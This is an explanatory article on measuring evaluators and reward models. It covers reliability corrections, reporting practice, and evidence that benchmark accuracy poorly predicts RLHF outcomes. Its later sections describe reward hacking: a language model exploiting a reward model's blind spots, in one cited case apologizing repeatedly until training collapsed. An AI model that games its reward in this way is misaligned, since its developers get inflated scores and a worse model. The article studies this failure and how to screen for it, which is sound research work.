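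A correction also doesn't strengthen the evidence that an evaluator is better than chance. Suppose a metric has a raw correlation of 0.15 on 100 responses, which gives a p-value of 0.14. With a reliability of 0.30, the corrected correlation is 0.27. An ordinary correlation of 0.27 on 100 responses would have a p-value of about 0.006, but the corrected correlation still has a p-value of 0.14, because dividing by √0.30 also makes the standard error almost twice as large. For the same reason, if the interval for the difference between two metrics includes zero before correction, it still includes zero after both ends are divided by the ceiling.

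Reliability does matter for testing whether an evaluator is below its ceiling. The judge with a corrected correlation of 0.73 is better than chance, since its raw interval of 0.28 to 0.52 excludes 0. But its corrected interval of 0.43 to 1.03 includes 1, so we can't conclude from those data that it has room for improvement.

### What to report

Reports should always give the raw score first, with its confidence interval and the number of items, because it requires the fewest assumptions and readers can apply their own correction. Whether the score needs correcting depends on its purpose. Shen and colleagues recommend no correction for explaining the ratings themselves, a correction for unreliability for explaining true performance among current employees, and a further correction for range restriction when the question is about applicants. A developer who wants to know how often the judge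 will match users' next ratings needs only the raw score.

The reliability should come next, along with the method used to estimate it, since methods can give quite different answers. Readers need to know whether the reliability describes one rater or a mean, how many ratings each item received, and whether the same people rated everything. Small details of the calculation matter too, and Maier and colleagues warn that the variance across repeats must use $n-1$ in the denominator, not $n$. With three ratings per item, using $n$ understates the noise by a third and turns a reliability of 0.75 into 0.83.

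When several reliability estimates are available, Sackett and colleagues prefer a local one, then one from a very similar setting, then a relevant meta-analysis, and they suggest averaging estimates that are equally credible. They point out that the higher reliability is the cautious choice because it produces the smaller correction. This holds for claims that an evaluator is good, but for a claim that it has a lot of room for improvement, the lower reliability is more cautious because it puts the evaluator closer to its ceiling.

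Sometimes researchers know only that the ceiling lies between their estimate and 1, for example when the evaluator is meant to predict the ratings of a particular group of people with lasting tastes. In such cases, Maier and colleagues recommend reporting an interval from the raw score to the score divided by the estimated ceiling, with the upper end clipped at 1. For a raw correlation of 0.65 and an estimated ceiling of 0.87, the interval is 0.65 to 0.75. If the upper end is clipped, the report should also give the unclipped value, since a value above 1 may indicate a leak or a bad reliability estimate.

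A complete report for the translation metric described earlier, assuming 300 outputs, might read: "The metric's correlation with the mean of ten ratings was 0.65 (95% interval 0.58 to 0.71, 300 outputs). The mean ratings had a reliability of 0.75, estimated from random halves of the panel with the Spearman–Brown formula. The corrected correlation was 0.75. None of the raters contributed to the metric's training data."

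The interval from the raw to the corrected figure covers uncertainty about the ceiling but not sampling error or shared error, so it isn't a confidence interval. In the length example, none of the three intervals would contain the actual correlation with quality. The interval would be 0.50 to 0.58 for the word counter (actual correlation 0), 0.71 to 0.82 for the quality metric (actual 1.00) and 0.87 to 1.00 for the copying metric (actual 0.82).

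Developers can check for known biases by reporting how strongly the evaluator's scores and the human ratings each correlate with features such as length. In the example, the correlation with word count is 0.50 for the mean ratings, 0.58 for the copying metric and 0 for the quality metric. The raters and the copying metric both tend to score longer responses higher, but only evidence about quality itself can show whether those responses deserve the higher scores.

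## Does a score near the ceiling make a reward model good for training?

A score near the ceiling does not necessarily make a reward model good for training. A test averages the reward model's accuracy over a fixed set of response pairs. During training, the reward model scores responses written by the language model being trained, which is pushed towards whatever scores highest. A reward model can be right on nearly every test pair and still ruin training if the few responses it overrates are among those it scores highest.

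The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. RLHF changes the language model itself, often with an algorithm called PPO, and usually penalizes it for moving far from its starting point. If this training reached its optimum, the probability of a response $y$ would be:

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

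Here $\pi_0$ is the starting probability, $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. With $\beta = 0.1$, if one response scores one point higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is multiplied by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The highest-scoring responses therefore matter far more in training than in an average over test pairs.

### Two reward models with the same corrected accuracy

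Suppose we rank a language model's possible responses by true quality, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, so a random response averages 0.5. A blurry reward model sorts them correctly into 25 equal bands, but orders the responses within each band at random. An exploitable reward model orders all responses correctly except the worst 1%, which it scores above all the others. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a real case of this kind, in which a reward model had learned to give high scores to apologies, and the language model kept apologizing until training collapsed.

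Two random responses fall in the same band 4% of the time, and the blurry reward model gets half of those pairs wrong. The exploitable one is wrong when exactly one of the two responses is from the worst 1%, which happens on 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 2% of pairs. Both are right on 98% of pairs. Against raters who are right 80% of the time, both get a raw score of 78.8%, just below the ceiling of 80%, and both have a corrected accuracy of 98%. The average true quality of the response they select is very different:

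| Responses to choose from | Perfect reward model | Blurry reward model | Exploitable reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

With 100 responses, the exploitable reward model does worse than a random choice, because 63% of such batches contain at least one of the bad responses.

Correcting for label noise can't reveal this difference. The correction divides each score's distance from chance by the same 0.6, which removes the effect of the raters' mistakes on the average score but doesn't show where the reward model's own mistakes are. Perfect labels would only raise both raw scores to 98%. If a benchmark's test responses come from other language models that never write the bad responses, the exploitable reward model even scores higher, at 100%, while the blurry one still scores about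 98%.

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for how such mistakes affect training with a penalty. The formula shows that average accuracy can matter little. A reward model that reverses the order of the best 10% of responses and ranks the rest correctly is right on 99% of pairs, while one that ranks the best 10% correctly and reverses the other 90% is right on only 19%. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.02$, which optimizes about as strongly as choosing the best of 50 responses, the formula puts the average trained response at the 92nd percentile of quality for the first model and the 97th for the second.

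Their experiments support this. They trained a language model with rewards from written grading criteria, which they refined by comparing pairs of responses. On one set of prompts, the trained model had a win rate of 36.8% against a stronger model when the criteria were refined using pairs of very good responses, and 33.5% when the pairs were merely good. However, GPT-4.1 both wrote the criteria and judged the results, so the gain may partly reflect its own preferences.

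### When accuracy would be enough

There is a model of errors under which accuracy does determine the outcome. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, consider a reward that equals the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. On average, the share of any gain in the reward that is real is then $\sigma_r^2/(\sigma_r^2 + \sigma^2)$, where $\sigma_r^2$ is the variance of the true reward and $\sigma^2$ that of the noise. This has the same form as reliability. They relate it to accuracy numerically, but a standard result for normal distributions gives an exact answer for an accuracy $a$:

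$$\text{real share of the gain} = \sin^2\!\left(\pi\left(a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right)$$

An accuracy of 75% predicts that half of the gain is real, and 90% predicts that about nine-tenths is. In best-of-n sampling, some reward models were far from the predicted curve, and models with similar accuracy led to different results.

The prediction fails if errors depend on quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) gives an example in which true quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The reward is exact for responses more than one standard deviation from the average, but has random errors with a standard deviation of 2 for the mediocre responses within that range. These errors average zero at every level of quality. Yet as selection gets stricter, the highest rewards go almost entirely to mediocre responses with large positive errors, and the average quality of the selected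 responses falls back to what it would be with no selection. If the errors were independent of quality, stricter selection would keep raising average quality.

### Why a perfectly accurate reward model can train slowly

Accuracy also ignores the size of the gaps between rewards. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines accuracy as the share of response pairs that the reward model ranks in the same order as the true reward. Suppose a language model writes one of two responses with equal probability, and the better one gets a reward that is higher by $g$. Training follows the slope of the expected reward, which is $g/4$ with respect to the log-odds of the better response. Reward models with gaps of 1 and 0.01 are both 100% accurate on this pair, but the slope is 100 times smaller for the second.

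Razin and colleagues measure this separation by the reward variance, the variance of the rewards across responses that the language model currently tends to write. In the example it is $g^2/4$. They prove that the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the average reward variance over the training prompts at the start of training. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. Multiplying every reward by a constant also changes the variance, so they put reward models on the same scale before comparing them.

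For a simplified language model with a separate parameter for each response, it follows that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow. Training can be fast with a reward model that ranks nearly every pair of responses wrongly, if it gives a single good response a much higher reward than all the others. The best reward model for one such language model may be a poor choice for another, because the variance of the rewards depends on which responses the language model writes.

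To test this on real language models, they trained Pythia-2.8B and used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They built five reward models from preference pairs, varying how many of the pairs came from Pythia's own responses and how many from UltraFeedback. For a sixth, they took the true reward and shrank the gaps between responses without changing their order. The table shows three of the five, the sixth, and the true reward itself:

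| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from Pythia | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from Pythia | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from Pythia | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Across the six reward models, the gain in true reward after one pass through the training prompts correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's responses and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback responses. An average of variance and accuracy correlated most strongly, at 0.94. For roughly the first two passes, training on one of the reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself.

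This doesn't show that accuracy is harmful. Variance and accuracy on Pythia's responses rank the five ordinary reward models in the same order, so only the artificial sixth model separates the two. The published rank correlations also imply that the sixth model finished fifth after one pass, ahead of the model with no pairs from Pythia, which had almost three times its variance. High variance also helps mostly by speeding up training. With longer training, the true reward stopped rising sooner under the imperfect reward models, and could fall.

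Razin and colleagues also trained several language models with four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The best reward model differed between language models and wasn't always the most accurate one. The lowest-scoring reward model had the highest variance for every language model and produced the largest gains in its own reward, but these gains didn't lead to higher true reward.

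### Comparing benchmark scores with trained models

The most direct test is to train language models with different reward models and see which benchmark scores predicted the results. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* did this in 2024 for its benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). Nine reward models each scored 16 responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the researchers paired the top-scoring response with another one and trained the same Llama model on these pairs with DPO, a method that learns directly from preferences. Users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models, then cast 12,190 votes on the trained models.

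The trained models had Arena scores between 1172 and 1216, against 1178 for the original. Four of the nine scored slightly below the original, though within the margin of error. The reward model's accuracy on human preferences best predicted these scores, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when the researchers judged each reward model by its weaker categories of prompts instead of its average, perhaps because training can exploit a weakness in any category. How well a reward model ranked whole systems was almost no help in predicting the scores.

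Noise in the votes explains little of the gap between 0.77 and 1. The Arena scores have margins of error of about 10 points and a standard deviation of 17, which implies a reliability of roughly 0.92 and a ceiling of 0.96. A bigger problem is that there are only nine reward models, so the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared dozens of measures, so the best one's correlation is probably partly due to luck. Chatbot Arena users supplied both the test labels and the final votes, so any shared taste for a style would raise the correlation. It did fall slightly when the researchers adjusted the votes for style.

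RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the results. Most of the nine reward models scored high on RewardBench, and this narrow range of scores would have weakened any positive correlation, but it wouldn't normally reverse one.

Wen and colleagues had more comparisons but no human votes. They trained ten reward models that differed only in how many of their training labels were randomly flipped, then used each in turn as the true reward for the others. The correlation between accuracy and the quality of the result was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.64 for PPO. The most informative test pairs contrasted a top response with a middling one for PPO, and a middling response with a poor one for best-of-n. PPO optimizes more strongly for high rewards, so it depends more on the order of the best responses.

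Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, found a much larger gap between the two uses. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with performance when each reward model chose among 16 responses. They also used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, a language model that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks beforehand:

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Task average after PPO |
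|---|---|---|
| Nine from the same model family, trained on similar prompts | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Three deliberately bad ones | 6.1 to 42.0 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Two trained on different prompts | 65.6 to 66.7 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 8B Instruct | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, improved the language model by only 0.4 points, while one that scored 49.8 improved it by 6.1 points. Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and the language model's improvement is 0.72. Without the three deliberately bad reward models, it is −0.72.

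The three reward models built on Llama 8B Instruct were the best of the 17 at choosing among 16 responses, so they aren't bad judges in general. Malik and colleagues attribute their failure in PPO to a mismatch between these reward models and the language model being trained. You could not have predicted the failure from their accuracy on PPE's human preferences, because they scored 63.2% to 63.5%, as high as the best of the nine successful reward models.

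*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares two reward models with nearly equal accuracy, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which both write an explanation before choosing a response. They scored within 0.6 points of each other on all three benchmarks, including 87.9% and 88.5%, respectively, on RewardBench 2. When each supplied the rewards for training Qwen3-8B, the rewards rose steadily in both runs, but the language model improved with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

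Lai and colleagues attribute this to the reasons the reward models gave for their choices. On RewardBench 2, 37% of RRM-32B's correct choices had a reason that didn't match the reference explanation, compared with 20% of Qwen3-14B's. A reward model that picks the better response because it has bullet points may later reward bullet points in a bad response. But Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and judged whether the reasons matched them. Qwen3-14B also belongs to the same family as the trained model, which could matter on its own, as in Malik and colleagues' results.

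*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports a rank correlation of only 0.37 between reward models' scores on its own benchmark and their PPO results. For two other benchmarks, the correlations were 0.03 and 0.14. These values appear to come from six reward models, which is too few to distinguish a correlation of 0.37 from zero.

### Accuracy as a screen

Accuracy is still useful for ruling out bad reward models. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, the two reward models with the lowest scores gave the two worst results, and the lowest, which scored 6.1, badly damaged the language model. They conclude that a good benchmark score is necessary but not sufficient for training. Razin and colleagues note that more accurate reward models are usually harder to exploit. In their experiments, training with more accurate models also tended to reach a given true reward with less change to the language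 model.

The case for accuracy is strongest in best-of-n sampling, where a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal because only the order of the rewards matters. *RM-Bench* (2024) found that reward models with higher benchmark scores chose better answers to coding and mathematics problems. The correlation of 0.87 on RewardBench 2 is probably higher than a developer would see when choosing among good reward models, since the 113 reward models covered a wide range of scores. Malik and colleagues also used a relatively weak language model to write the responses, because responses from stronger models varied too little in quality to separate the reward models.

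A developer can make the screen more informative by testing on responses from the language model that will be trained and having people check the highest-scoring ones. In the example above, 100 random pairs would show about two mistakes by either reward model. But if the developer took each reward model's top-scoring response from each of 100 batches of 100 responses, about 63 of the exploitable model's choices would be among the worst responses the language model can write, compared with none of the blurry model's choices.
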